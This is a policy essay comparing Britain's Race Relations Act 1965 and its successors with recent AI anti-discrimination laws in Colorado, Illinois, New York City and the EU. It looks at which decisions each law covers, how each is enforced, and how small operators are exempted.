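# Is Britain's Race Relations Act 1965 a precedent for regulating discrimination by AI systems?

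## The 1965 Act and the AI laws compared with it

The Race Relations Act 1965 was the first law in Great Britain against racial discrimination. It received royal assent on 8 November 1965 and took effect on 8 December. The Act made it unlawful to keep people out of certain public places, or to serve them worse there, on the ground of colour, race, or ethnic or national origins. It did not cover employment, most housing or shops. Parliament created the Race Relations Board to oversee complaints. The Board could try to settle disputes but could not order a publican or hotelier to do anything.

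Legislators in the United States and Europe are now writing their first laws on discrimination by software that scores or sorts people who apply for jobs, loans or homes. They have to settle many of the questions Parliament settled in 1965, including which decisions to cover, whom to exempt, how to find offenders and what to do with them.

The 1965 Act can be a precedent for AI law only in the everyday sense, as a record of what one legislature tried and what resulted. To a lawyer, a precedent is an earlier court decision that later courts must follow. The Act was a statute, which Parliament repealed in 1976, and it never had legal force in Colorado or Brussels.

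### What the Act forbade

Pressure for such a law dated from at least 1958, when riots broke out in Notting Hill and Nottingham. The Labour backbencher Fenner Brockway presented a race relations bill to Parliament nine times in the 1950s without success, according to *The Origins of the Race Relations Act* (Sooben 1990). Sooben calls the 1965 Act "a weak measure" and sees it partly as compensation for the tighter immigration controls that the same Labour government proposed in August 1965.

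The government gave its own reasons for a narrow law. Sir Frank Soskice, the Home Secretary, introduced the Bill as a public order measure, arguing that repeated open insults in public places bred ill will that might end in disturbances (Hansard, *Race Relations Bill*). Lord Stonham, the Home Office minister who took the Bill through the House of Lords, added that the law should deal with abuses that were happening or threatened, not theoretical ones, and that a law that went too far might "revolt and offend rather than guide public opinion" (Hansard, 1965). Critics named the largest omissions before the Bill became law. Lord Derwent, answering Stonham in that debate, pointed out that it did not cover housing or jobs, where the friction was worst.

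Under the central clause, the proprietor, manager and employees of a "place of public resort" could not "practise discrimination" against anyone seeking entry, facilities or services. The Act listed these places, which included pubs, hotels, cinemas and buses. A landlord who let black customers in could still break the law. Soskice's examples included confining them to one bar, overcharging them, and deliberately serving them slowly. Landlords could turn away a customer for being drunk, dirty or disorderly, if that was the real reason.

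Because the clause used the verb "practise", it prohibited a course of conduct, meaning repeated discrimination. Stonham explained that single acts were not unlawful under it. A court could act only on proof of a course of conduct.

Under the Act, a landlord who refused on racial grounds to let a tenant pass on or sublet a tenancy was acting unreasonably in law, if the tenant needed the landlord's consent. The Act also made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to stir up racial hatred by threatening, abusive or insulting words, but this offence has little bearing on automated decisions. The Act did not extend to Northern Ireland, and its discrimination clause did not bind the Crown, so it did not cover government departments.

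### From complaint to court

Suppose that in 1966 a landlord in Birmingham refuses to serve a Jamaican customer on three evenings because he is black. The customer complains to a conciliation committee, a local body of volunteers under the Board. Sooben counts seven of these committees, organised by region. The committee investigates and tries to get the two sides to reach an agreement that includes an assurance from the landlord about his future conduct. Soskice told the Commons in July 1965 that the procedure was "as informal as it can be" and stressed that it was not judicial (Hansard, *Race Relations Bill*, 1965). The committee could consider a complaint about a single evening, but one evening was not normally enough for court action.

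If the landlord will not settle, the committee reports to the Board. The Board had a chairman and two other members, whom the Home Secretary appointed but did not direct in individual cases. It appointed the committees, made an annual report that went before Parliament, and decided what to do about disputes the committees had failed to resolve. In the Birmingham case, if the Board thinks there has been a course of discriminatory conduct that is likely to continue, it passes the case to the Attorney General, the government's chief legal officer in England and Wales. Scottish cases went to the Lord Advocate.

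The Attorney General then decides whether the public interest calls for proceedings. If proceedings go ahead, usually in the county court, the judge must decide afresh whether the conduct was persistent and likely to continue. If so, the judge can grant an injunction, a court order to stop. A landlord who disobeys it is in contempt of court and may go to prison.

The customer gets no money from any of this and cannot start the case himself. Soskice accepted in Hansard (1965) that the clause created no new tort (a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue). Stonham explained that the proceedings were meant to stop conduct aimed at a whole class of people, many of whom had lost nothing that a court could measure in money.

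The Act contained a sanction, so descriptions of it as a law without compulsion are only partly right. The Race Relations Board could refer persistent discrimination to the Attorney General, who could apply for an injunction, as Inner Temple Library's *Race Relations Act 1965* (2015) explains. The Board itself had only the power to mediate, as UK Parliament's web page *First Report of the Race Relations Board* states. It could not even summon a witness, as the Labour MP Maurice Orbach complained in a debate in December 1966 (Hansard, 1966).

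In practice the sanction was remote. According to Sooben, four cases reached the Attorney General up to 1968. Someone drafting a statute today should still distinguish a remote sanction from a missing one, because the two problems need different repairs. If a law has no sanction, the drafter must add one. The 1965 Act already had a fairly severe sanction, but it came only at the end of a long process, and the decision to seek it belonged to the Attorney General rather than the victim or the Board.

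### The kind of place, and not its size

A second, easier misreading is that Parliament exempted small traders. The Act's best-known gaps are shops and private boarding houses, and both terms suggest small businesses.

The wording does not support this. Hansard's *Race Relations Bill* records the clause as it stood in the Lords that autumn, on the evening when the government meant to finish with the Bill. The clause applies to "any hotel, and any restaurant, café, public house" or other place that supplies food or drink for the public to consume there, and to the other kinds of place it lists. Whether a place is covered depends on what happens there, not on its floor space, staff or turnover. The law therefore covered a café with four tables but not a department store or a corner shop, although a restaurant inside the department store would have fallen within the words about food and drink.

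Soskice, the Home Secretary, left shops out because he thought of a place of public resort as somewhere people go to stay for a time and enjoy what it provides in the company of others. Even a large shop did not fit that description, so this exclusion was not based on size either. Lord Airedale, who wanted a longer list of places, repeated Soskice's reasoning to the Lords.

Boarding houses fell outside the Act for a related reason. The Bill took its definition of "hotel" from the Hotel Proprietors Act 1956, under which a hotel is a house that takes any traveller who seems able to pay and is fit to be received. Private hotels and boarding houses with long-term residents did not take all such travellers, and the number of rooms made no difference. Soskice said that if such a house had a restaurant open to the general public, the restaurant was covered.

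The Act's provisions on tenancies come closer to a small-premises exemption, a rule that frees small or shared premises from a discrimination law. They exempted a landlord who lived in the house and shared some of the accommodation with the tenant. Soskice's example was a widow who lets part of her home to add to her pension and shares the bathroom or the garden. The exemption depended on whether people lived together, not on the number of rooms. The Act contained no such exemption for businesses, which matters if it is cited for or against exempting small businesses from an AI law.

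### The Acts that followed

Parliament changed the law three more times in ways that matter for the comparison.

- The Race Relations Act 1968 extended it to employment, housing, and goods and services, and, as Sooben notes, let the Board investigate without a complaint and bring proceedings itself.
- The Race Relations Act 1976 banned indirect as well as direct discrimination, set up the Commission for Racial Equality, and let people take complaints to tribunals and courts, according to UK Parliament's *1965 Race Relations Act gallery*.
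- The Equality Act 2010 replaced the separate discrimination laws with a single one covering nine "protected characteristics", of which race is one, as Maria Miller wrote when she chaired the House of Commons committee on the subject.

### An automated decision

An employer advertises a warehouse job and receives 2,000 applications. To save its staff from reading them all, it buys a screening tool from a software company. The company built the tool from records of past applicants. It marked which of them employers had hired and kept, then fitted a statistical model to find which features of an application were associated with that outcome. The tool scores each new application from 0 to 100. The employer's staff read the 100 highest-scoring applications, and the employer rejects the rest.

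The software company is the developer, which makes the automated system, and the employer is the deployer, which uses it to make decisions about people. A firm that builds and uses its own tool is both. The 1965 clause had no counterpart to the developer because it bound only those who owned, managed or worked in the place where the refusal happened.

Race can affect the score even if nobody enters it as data. If the employers in the old records preferred white applicants, the model may favour traits that were more common among white applicants in those records, such as a particular postcode or school. The customer in the Birmingham pub knew that the landlord had refused him and could see whom the landlord served instead, but the warehouse applicant who scores 61 gets only a refusal letter and cannot compare himself with the other 1,999 applicants to tell whether race played a part. However,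 the tool can keep every score it gives, whereas landlords kept no record of whom they turned away and why.

An AI fairness statute places duties on developers or deployers to prevent or expose this sort of discrimination. Colorado passed a broad one in 2024. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by systems that play a substantial part in a "consequential decision", meaning one about something such as a job, a home, a loan or medical care. The state postponed that Act in 2025 and replaced it in 2026, so any reference to "the Colorado law" needs a year.

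New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is much narrower. Employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if it has had a recent bias audit, which calculates how often the tool selects members of different groups. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

Laws that took effect in Texas and Illinois on 1 January 2026 differ on whether a complainant has to show intent. The Texas law forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act so that an employer can break it by using AI that has the effect of discriminating. Illinois employers must also give notice that they use AI in employment decisions.

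The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is a general law on AI, and fairness is only one part of it. It classes systems for recruitment and for judging people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It requires the "provider", its word for the developer, to examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Deployers have a shorter set of duties.

Britain has no AI fairness statute. It relies chiefly on the Equality Act 2010, which applies to an employer's choice among applicants whether a manager or software made it. Britain began in 1965 with a law covering a list of places, and for now it has a general one that does not depend on the technology used.

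### Three questions for each choice

Anyone drafting or assessing an AI fairness statute can ask three questions about each choice Parliament made in the 1965 Act: what gap appeared afterwards, whether AI laws repeat the feature that left it, and whether automation widens or narrows it.

The 1965 Act did not cover employment, so an employer could turn away every black applicant without breaking it. Orbach told the Commons in December 1966 that the Board had received 198 cases in recent months and could not deal with many of them, including 66 about jobs. The AI laws do cover employment. New York City's applies only to hiring and promotion, and those of Illinois and the EU also cover hiring. If a legislature did leave employment out, automation would make the omission worse, because a hundred employers can buy the same tool and turn down the same people.

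The third answer is the opposite for the course of conduct. Proving a course of conduct against a landlord meant collecting evidence of several refusals, made on different evenings, from people who might never have met. A screening tool applies one scoring rule to all 2,000 applicants, so its conduct is repeated from the first day, and an investigator who can obtain the scores can count the repetitions.

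## Deciding which decisions the law covers

Labour had promised in its 1964 manifesto to legislate on discrimination in public places and on incitement, and the Bill that Soskice brought to the Commons in May 1965 did little more than that. His public order argument was about discrimination that took place "perhaps in the presence of many onlookers". According to Hansard, he accepted that whether immigrants settled as equal citizens would also depend on jobs, housing, schools and social services, but he had deliberately given the Bill a narrower aim.

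That aim led him to places where strangers met in front of one another. The list had four groups:

- hotels, restaurants, cafés, pubs and anywhere else that supplied food or drink for people to consume there
- theatres, cinemas, dance halls, sports grounds, swimming pools and other places of public entertainment or recreation
- vehicles, ships and aircraft on regular public services, with premises such as waiting rooms
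- places of public resort that a council or other public authority maintained, such as museums, libraries and municipal markets.

Soskice left out clubs because they by nature choose their members, and taxis because a driver who refused a fare without reasonable cause already committed an offence. In July the Conservative MP Dame Joan Vickers tried to add places of worship. Soskice replied, according to Hansard (1965), that the list covered the places where "this sort of friction" could arise, and that he found it almost unthinkable that a British church would bar anyone because of their origin. Another Conservative, Norman St John-Stevas, said in the same debate that the clause should apply to all public places.

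Soskice's reason for leaving out jobs and housing had more to do with the penalty. The Bill at first made discrimination a crime, with a fine of £50 for a first offence and £100 for any later one. He told the Commons that a law on employment and housing would need different sanctions, perhaps civil ones as in the United States and Canada, though he thought informal conciliation would probably suit Britain better. By July the government had replaced the criminal penalty for discrimination with conciliation. The Bill still left out jobs and housing, although it now contained roughly the procedure he had thought suitable for them.

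So the public order purpose only partly explains the list. Issues Online's *Racial & Ethnic Discrimination* attributes the list's narrowness to timidity and compromise with fierce political opposition. The two explanations are compatible, since a government with a bare majority had good reason to choose a purpose that needed only a short list. But the short list did not satisfy the opposition. Peter Thorneycroft, who led the Conservative attack, objected to the criminal penalties but also complained that the Bill ignored jobs, council houses and shops, and so aimed at the "extreme outer edge of the target".

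The Act's treatment of shops is the hardest to reconcile with its purpose, because a refusal at a shop counter has onlookers too. That may be why Soskice also needed the idea that people go to a place of public resort to stay for a while. As a result, a publican could not make a practice of refusing beer to black customers, but the owner of an off-licence, a shop selling alcohol to take away, could refuse them the same beer every day. Lord Wade, a Liberal peer, pointed out this oddity in a Lords debate of June 1967 (Hansard, 1967). He added that one of the three cases to have reached the Attorney General by then involved ample evidence of flagrant discrimination, but had met the argument that the premises were not a place of public resort.

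A list also gives people a reason to change their arrangements so that it no longer covers them. The Conservative MP C. M. Woodhouse warned in July 1965 that a publican could let one of his bars permanently to a "club" made up of his regular customers and go on excluding minorities there. Theatres already turned themselves into clubs to escape controls on what they could stage.

### What happened to the complaints

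In its first report, the Board counted 327 complaints up to 31 March 1967 and put 238 of them outside its powers, which leaves 89 (27.2 per cent) in scope. Lord Stonham gave the same total for the Board's first year in the 1967 Lords debate, and said that less than 30 per cent of the complaints fell within the discrimination clause. Bourne's *The Race Relations Act 1965* (2015), which takes its figures from a 1969 book by Sheila Patterson, gives 309 complaints up to 31 March 1967, with 85 (27.5 per cent) in scope. Neither the Board nor Bourne explains the difference, but it hardly affects the share in scope.

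Wade sorted the discrimination that fell outside the Act into four fields: employment and housing, which were the two largest; services such as insurance, car hire and credit; and places that most people would call public but the Act did not, such as off-licences. The best available figure for a single field is Orbach's count from December 1966, in which 66 of 198 complaints were about jobs. If that one-third share held until March 1967, jobs accounted for about 109 of the 238 complaints the Board could not take up.

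The Act's list of covered places included museums, aircraft and swimming pools, but 54 of the 89 complaints within its scope in the first year were about pubs.

The total of 327 complaints is a poor guide to how much discrimination there was, though Stonham called it "gratifyingly low". Political and Economic Planning (PEP), a research institute, surveyed 974 immigrants at about the same time, and 36 per cent of them said they had personally experienced discrimination in employment. That is about 350 people, more than had complained to the Board from the whole of Great Britain, though their answers may have covered many years. Stonham himself said that complaints had risen sharply since the two reports came out, and he took this to mean that many people had not known what the Board could do.

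Bourne argues that by banning discrimination only in public places, the Act "gave the green light" to it everywhere else. The evidence cannot settle this. PEP's first survey found substantial discrimination in jobs and housing, but it was made only after the Act was in force, so it could not show whether discrimination had grown. The figures do support the milder verdict of Mark Bonham Carter, the Board's first chairman, who wrote in *Black and White Britain*, published in the London Review of Books, that the Act "missed the main areas where discrimination actually bit".

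### Lists of decisions

The 1965 Act listed the places it covered. Legislators working on AI also use lists, but they list kinds of decision, which they choose according to what a person stands to lose.

Colorado's 2026 law covers consequential decisions about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. The law applies to a tool only if it is used to "materially influence" one of these decisions.

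The EU AI Act lists particular high-risk uses in each of eight areas. Under employment it includes software that filters job applications or helps decide on promotion and dismissal. Under essential services it includes software that assesses creditworthiness, prices life and health insurance, or decides who gets public benefits. The other areas are education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, policing, migration, and the courts and elections.

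A system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes having no material influence on the outcome of a decision. It can qualify by doing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, flagging departures from earlier patterns of decisions for a person to review, or preparing material for somebody else's assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work, never qualifies. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasoning before putting the system on the market.

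As of December 2026, neither set of duties applies. Colorado's begin on 1 January 2027. The EU's duties for listed high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

| Decision | 1965 Act | Colorado's list | EU high-risk list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring a worker | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lending to a person | No | Yes | Yes, except fraud detection |
| Letting a private home | Only a landlord's consent to pass on or sublet a tenancy | Yes | Only if the tool judges creditworthiness |
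| Selling motor insurance | No | Yes | No |
| Serving a customer in a shop | No | No | Only if the tool identifies people by biometrics |
| Serving a customer in a pub | Yes | No | Only if the tool identifies people by biometrics |

The AI lists contain much of what the 1965 Act left out and omit most of what it covered. Suppose a chain of pubs buys software that scores customers at the door for their risk of causing trouble, and the software turns away black customers more often than white ones. The 1965 Act covered refusals of entry to pubs, but Colorado's list does not. The list also omits a supermarket's decisions about which discounts to offer different shoppers, and a dating app's decisions about whose profile others see.

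The EU's omissions are closer to those of the 1965 Act. The EU's list leaves out motor insurance and most decisions by private landlords about which tenants to accept. PEP found substantial discrimination in both fields in 1967.

Applying an AI law requires judging how much the software contributed to a decision, which is often unclear because both people and software are involved. This question did not arise under the 1965 Act, which listed the places it covered. Pubs were on the list, so nobody had to work out how much a pub had contributed to a refusal.

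In the warehouse example, the employer would have a weak case for saying that its own staff chose whom to hire, because they read only 100 of the 2,000 applications and the score alone ruled out the other 1,900. But suppose the tool wrote a three-line summary of every application and the staff read all 2,000 summaries. A summary might leave out experience that would have won an applicant an interview, yet the employer could still say that the tool only did preparatory work. The EU's rule on profiling would cover a summary that evaluated the applicant. It is debatable whether the rule would cover one that only shortened the application.

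A developer could try to avoid the law by calling a ranking tool a filing aid, much as Woodhouse's publican could call his bar a club. Drafters can make that harder by defining software as having influenced a decision if a different output could have changed who got the interview. That test would cover the summaries, but not a program that only stores applications in order of arrival, as long as the employer reads them all.

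### General discrimination law behind the list

A gap in an AI law leaves people with more protection than a gap in the 1965 Act did. In Britain in 1966, a rejected job applicant had no general discrimination law to fall back on, and the common law, which judges develop case by case, did not treat racial discrimination as a wrong in itself.

A few older rules gave limited help. The Liberal MP Jeremy Thorpe told the Commons in July 1965 that he had opposed publicans' licences at local licensing hearings, and that one publican had given undertakings and then stopped discriminating. St John-Stevas described a case in the Midlands in which the justices renewed a licence even though the licensee had admitted operating a colour bar. Soskice assured Woodhouse that the Bill would not interfere with any existing right. That was true, but it did not help a man who could not get a job because he was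 black, since he had no existing right to protect.

Today most uses that an AI list omits are still subject to some other law. If a shop in Colorado bars black customers because a face-recognition system wrongly matches them to shoplifters, its decision is not on the state's AI list. But the customers may have a claim under Colorado's anti-discrimination law, which covers businesses that sell to the public. A landlord in the EU who uses software to reject tenants because of their ethnic origin falls outside most of the AI Act's high-risk list, but breaks the national laws that implement the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000.

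In 1967, discrimination outside the Act's scope was usually lawful, whereas a decision outside the scope of an AI law is usually exempt from the extra duties on software. This difference is the main reason for caution in using the 1965 figures against a modern list of covered decisions.

However, the general discrimination law behind the list has gaps too. EU law forbids discrimination at work on grounds of religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but it has no equivalent general ban for housing and shops. If screening software rejects disabled tenants, they have to rely on whatever their own country's law provides.

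A right to sue is also of little use to somebody who does not know that it applies. The notices, records or assessments that AI laws require are most likely to reveal that software played a part in a refusal, but the laws require them only for the uses they list. If software outside the list rejects a tenant because of her race, she may have a good legal claim but no reason to suspect it.

A drafter should therefore state in the statute that the list does not narrow any other discrimination law, and that a business that complies with the AI duties can still be liable under the general law. Otherwise a court may have to decide whether the legislature meant the AI law to replace the general one.

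### Amending the general law, as Illinois did

Illinois added its AI rule to its existing discrimination statute, the Human Rights Act. The amendment bans AI that has a discriminatory effect in recruitment, hiring, promotion, selection for training, discipline, dismissal or the terms of employment. It also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic.

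The Illinois amendment has no threshold like Colorado's "materially influence" and no exemption for minor tasks. If the warehouse employer used the summary-writing tool in Illinois, the case would depend on whether using it had a discriminatory effect. The employer could not end the case by showing that the tool only prepared material for its staff.

The AI rule applies only to employment, but the statute that contains it already forbids discrimination in housing, credit and places open to the public. Other parts of that statute, administered by the same state agency, therefore cover the use of software in those fields.

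The Illinois route is also limited, because its AI provision applies to employers and not to the companies that build the tools. Employers must give notice, but nobody has to assess a tool before using it. Colorado's and the EU's laws both put duties on developers, and the EU's begin before a system reaches its first user. For a legislature whose general discrimination law is already broad, the best course is probably both to make clear in that law that it applies to decisions made with software and to keep a separate list of the uses that need records and checks.

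### The cost of a longer list

Lawmakers keep lists short mainly to limit the burden on providers and officials. Under the EU Act, the provider of every high-risk system has duties on data, records and human oversight, and officials have to be able to check that these are met. If the list included every program that sorts people, a cinema's seat-booking software might need the same paperwork as a bank's credit model, and officials would spend their time on thousands of harmless systems. With a short list, a business can also tell quickly whether it has any duties.

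Critics made a similar argument in 1965. A. R. Wise, a Conservative MP, complained that a publican might spend time, money and effort defending himself before a conciliation committee and be unable to recover his costs, even if the committee rejected the complaint.

But most of the cost comes from the paperwork, and the law can ban the cinema from discriminating without requiring it to file an assessment. Legislators should therefore decide where discrimination is unlawful separately from which uses need records. The 1965 Act used one list for both, so leaving shops off it spared shopkeepers the procedure but also left them free to discriminate.

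Automation also weakens the cost argument as it applies to the most widely used tools. A developer can examine a hiring tool once and sell it to a hundred employers, which spreads the cost of the examination over all the applicants those employers score. The argument is stronger for a tool that one firm builds for its own use.

A better argument for a narrow first list is that it may win support for a wider one later, and the 1965 Act supplies some evidence for this. The Board reported that the Act had been "workable and effective" in the field it clearly covered. Lord Aberdare, a Conservative peer, told the Lords in June 1967 that people were generally reluctant to consider such legislation, but that the Board's arguments for covering employment and housing had impressed him, partly because it had handled complaints so tactfully under the existing Act. Starting with pubs may have helped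 to win over people who would have resisted a law on jobs in 1965.

Under the narrow 1965 Act, people who faced discrimination over a job or a home had no remedy until the 1968 Act took effect that November, almost three years after the first Act. A legislature that starts by covering only a few kinds of decision should decide at the outset how it will find out if it needs to cover more.

### Measuring what the list leaves out

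The simplest measure is the out-of-scope share, which is the proportion of complaints that a regulator turns away because the law does not cover them. In the Board's first count, this was 238 of 327 complaints, or 73 per cent.

The breakdown by field is as useful as the total, because a legislature can use it to decide what to add. The Board called for a wider Act in its first report, as Roy Jenkins, by then Home Secretary, confirmed (Hansard, 1967). A month later he announced that the government would extend the law to employment, housing, insurance and credit, and would define public places more widely (Hansard, 1967). These nearly match the four fields into which Wade had sorted the excluded cases.

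The share of complaints outside the law's scope should fall when the law widens, and it did. From November 1968 to the end of 1971 the Board dealt with 3,423 cases under the new Act, of which 1,287 (38 per cent) were outside its scope or withdrawn (Hansard, 1972). The out-of-scope share alone must have been lower, since that figure includes withdrawn complaints.

A campaign can raise the share of complaints that are out of scope. Inside Housing's *60 years on the story of the Race Relations Act 1965* reports that the Campaign Against Racial Discrimination, a pressure group that wanted a stronger Act, sent the Board more than 150 complaints, 90 per cent of which were out of scope. If all of these were among the Board's first 327, removing them leaves about 177 complaints, of which about 103 were out of scope. That lowers the share from 73 to 58 per cent, so most complaints would have been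 out of scope even without the campaign. A regulator should record which complaints come from organised campaigns and publish the out-of-scope share with and without them.

Complaint counts can understate discrimination that a law does not cover, because people who know their case is excluded have little reason to complain. After the 1968 Act extended the law to employment, the Department of Employment and Productivity recorded 427 complaints about jobs in about six months (Hansard, 1969). That was more than the Race Relations Board had received on all subjects up to March 1967.

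This second error is likely to be larger for an AI law, because many people will not know that software played a part in the decision. The regulator can reduce it by taking in every complaint and recording whether it rejected any because the decision was not on the list, the tool had too little influence, or the statute exempted the business. Each reason calls for a different amendment. The regulator can also work with the agency that enforces general discrimination law. When that agency investigates a landlord or a shop, it can ask whether software helped to make the decision, and count the cases where software helped but the AI law did not apply.

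## Deciding whether small operators are exempt

If a statute exempts a business, usually for being small, the regulator may have to reject complaints against it. The 1965 Act is not a precedent for exempting small businesses, because none of its exclusions depended on size. The British precedent is the 1968 Act, which gave small employers a four-year concession.

### Boarding houses and shared homes in 1965

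The 1965 Bill took its definition of a hotel from the *Hotel Proprietors Act 1956*, which was about innkeepers. The common law had long obliged innkeepers to take in travellers. In 1944 the West Indian cricketer Learie Constantine won five guineas in damages from a London hotel company that had refused him a room because of his colour. So for overnight guests, the 1965 Act mainly covered hotels that already had to accept them. Boarding houses and private hotels for long-term residents had no such duty, and the Act covered only their public restaurants.

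Soskice described this line to the Commons but did not explain why long-term residents needed less protection than travellers. He did explain the exemption for landlords who shared their homes, such as the widow in his example. He said that overriding her wishes would not help relations between the people in the house and would "unduly inhibit the freedom of private choice" (Hansard). The conditions were fairly strict, since the landlord had to be sharing more than the hall and stairs when the tenant asked for consent.

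The exemption mattered less than the example suggests, because the tenancy clause dealt only with a landlord's consent to pass on or sublet a tenancy. The widow could refuse to let the room to a black applicant whether or not she shared her bathroom, and a company that owned a block of flats could refuse to let him one.

### The exemptions of 1968

The exemptions became more important when Parliament extended the law to housing and jobs. The *Race Relations Act 1968* (1968) named boarding houses among the services it covered, which closed the gap left by the borrowed definition. It then exempted a landlord who met three conditions:

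- The landlord lived on the premises and meant to stay.
- The landlord shared some accommodation, other than storage and means of access, with people from outside the household.
- The premises were small, which meant room for no more than two other households with separate lettings or, in a house not let in that way, no more than six other people. For the first two years the limit of six was twelve.

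A landlady with six lodgers and one bathroom could therefore still refuse an applicant for a vacant room on racial grounds. The exemption did not cover a landlady with fifteen lodgers or a landlord who lived elsewhere.

The 1968 Act exempted employers with up to 25 employees for the first two years, and those with up to ten for the next two. Some descriptions of the Bill give limits of ten and then five, but those are not the limits in the Act as passed. The Act took effect in November 1968, so the exemption ended in November 1972, and from then on the same rule applied to employers of every size.

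The exemptions for shared housing and for people employed in a private household, such as a cook or a nanny, had no end date. Parliament therefore treated homes and small businesses differently within a single Act. A temporary exemption suits a difficulty that shrinks with time, such as a small employer's need to learn new rules. A landlady's objection to sharing her bathroom would be the same in 1972 as in 1968, so an exemption based on it, if justified at all, should have no end date.

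### What became of the home exemption

Parliament kept an exemption for small shared dwellings in the Race Relations Act 1976. In 2003 the government narrowed the exemption so that it no longer covered most racial discrimination, to comply with the EU's Racial Equality Directive.

The Equality Act 2010 still has a small-premises exemption with nearly the same limits. The landlord or a relative must live there, some rooms must be shared, and there can be at most two other households or six other people. But the exemption does not cover race discrimination. A landlady who shares her bathroom with lodgers may accept only women, but she may not reject anyone because of race. The Act has no exemption for small employers.

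Members of the US Congress debating the Civil Rights Act of 1964 argued about a figure similar to Soskice's widow, an imaginary "Mrs Murphy" who rented out rooms in her own house. That Act exempts lodgings for travellers with no more than five rooms to let if the proprietor lives in the building. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 exempts an owner who lives in a building with homes for up to four households, though the ban on discriminatory advertising still applies.

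These exemptions protect landlords who discriminate by race less than they appear to. In *Jones v. Alfred H. Mayer Co.* (1968), the US Supreme Court held that the Civil Rights Act of 1866 bars private owners, as well as public bodies, from discriminating by race when they sell or rent property. That Act has no "Mrs Murphy" exemption for small landlords.

Congress phased in the law's employment rules by employer size, as Parliament did. The 1964 Act covered employers with at least 100 workers in its first year and those with at least 25 by 1968. Congress lowered the figure to 15 in 1972 and has left it there, so the main federal law on job discrimination still doesn't cover a firm with a dozen staff. State law may cover such a firm. The Illinois Human Rights Act, including its new AI provision, covers employers with one or more employees.

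### Small firms in the AI laws

In its original form, Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) excused deployers with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees from running a risk management programme, carrying out impact assessments, and publishing a statement on their website about the systems they used and how they managed the risks.

A deployer qualified for the relief only if it did not train the system on its own data, used the system for purposes the developer had disclosed, and gave consumers any comparable impact assessment that the developer had completed and passed on. A 20-person firm that qualified still had to tell applicants about the system, give reasons for an adverse decision, and let them correct wrong data and appeal. If it discovered that the system had discriminated, it had to notify the Attorney General within 90 days.

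Legislators tried to widen the relief before any of this took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB25-318* (2025) would have raised the staff limit for exemption from some duties. Another Colorado bill that year would have exempted every business with either fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue. Neither became law. If every state had adopted the 250-employee limit, it would have exempted about 99 per cent of US employers.

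Published accounts disagree about whether Colorado's 2026 replacement law kept any relief for small deployers. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote in May that the law had no exemption for them. *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026), an article on the legal news site LawFuel, reported a conditional exemption for organisations with 40 or fewer employees, and advised readers to check the figure against the enrolled bill, the final text that both chambers passed.

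The enrolled text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) confirms Alston & Bird's reading. It defines a deployer as any person doing business in Colorado who deploys a covered system. The bill makes special provision for insurers and health care providers, among others, but none of its exemptions depends on the number of staff.

Despite this change, small firms kept nearly all of their old relief, because the 2026 law dropped all three duties from which the 2024 Act had excused them, and did so for deployers of every size. The remaining duties are mostly to give notices, keep records, correct data and offer human review. A deployer has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which may give a very small firm some leeway.

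California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The act covers a business if its annual revenue exceeds roughly $26 million, if it buys, sells or shares the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or if it makes at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such data. Colorado's rules will usually cover a local employer with 30 staff, but California's usually won't.

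The EU AI Act applies its high-risk duties to small firms but makes compliance cheaper for them. Small and medium-sized providers, which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets, may file simplified technical documents. They also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under official supervision, and face lower maximum fines. A small employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool has the same basic duties as a large one.

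| Law | Who gets relief | What the relief removes |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 Act | Landlords sharing their home | The rule on consent to pass on or sublet a tenancy |
| 1968 Act, housing | Resident landlords of small shared premises | The ban on discrimination |
| 1968 Act, jobs | Employers with up to 25 staff, then ten, until 1972 | The ban on discrimination |
| Equality Act 2010 | Resident landlords of small shared premises | The ban, except for race |
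| US Civil Rights Act of 1964, jobs | Employers with fewer than 15 staff | The ban on discrimination |
| Colorado, 2024 | Deployers with fewer than 50 staff | Three duties to assess, manage and publish risks |
| Colorado, 2026 | Nobody on grounds of size | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Small and medium-sized firms | Some paperwork and part of the maximum fine |

The older exemptions let small operators discriminate, while the AI exemptions excuse them from showing that they don't discriminate and leave any general ban in place. Anyone who cites the landladies of the 1960s to oppose or support relief for small deployers is therefore comparing two rather different kinds of exemption.

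### Privacy in the home and the cost of compliance

Soskice's argument for the widow was about privacy, because she had to live with the person she accepted and the government thought it should not regulate that choice. The argument for relieving a small deployer is about money, because an assessment costs roughly the same whether a firm hires four people a year or a thousand. At an invented price of $20,000, the small firm would pay $5,000 per hire and the large one $20.

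The privacy argument does not support the cost argument, because accepting a black tenant would have cost the widow nothing. Nor does privacy justify exempting a haulage company with 30 staff, since its applicants would not be sharing anyone's home. If the company buys a tool that rejects most applicants before any of its staff have read their names, it can hardly claim that the law interferes with a personal choice.

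The Race Relations Act 1968 suggests how far the privacy argument should go when a private person uses a commercial service. It let people who owned and wholly occupied their home discriminate when they sold it, but only if they did not use an estate agent or advertise. The Equality Act 2010 keeps an exemption with the same condition, but it no longer lets the seller discriminate by race.

Suppose a landlady today pays for an online service that scores people who want to rent her spare room. She will live with the lodger, so she still has some claim to privacy, and an AI fairness statute could reasonably exempt her. The company that scores the applicants has no such claim. It may be scoring people for 50,000 other landlords who live nowhere near their tenants.

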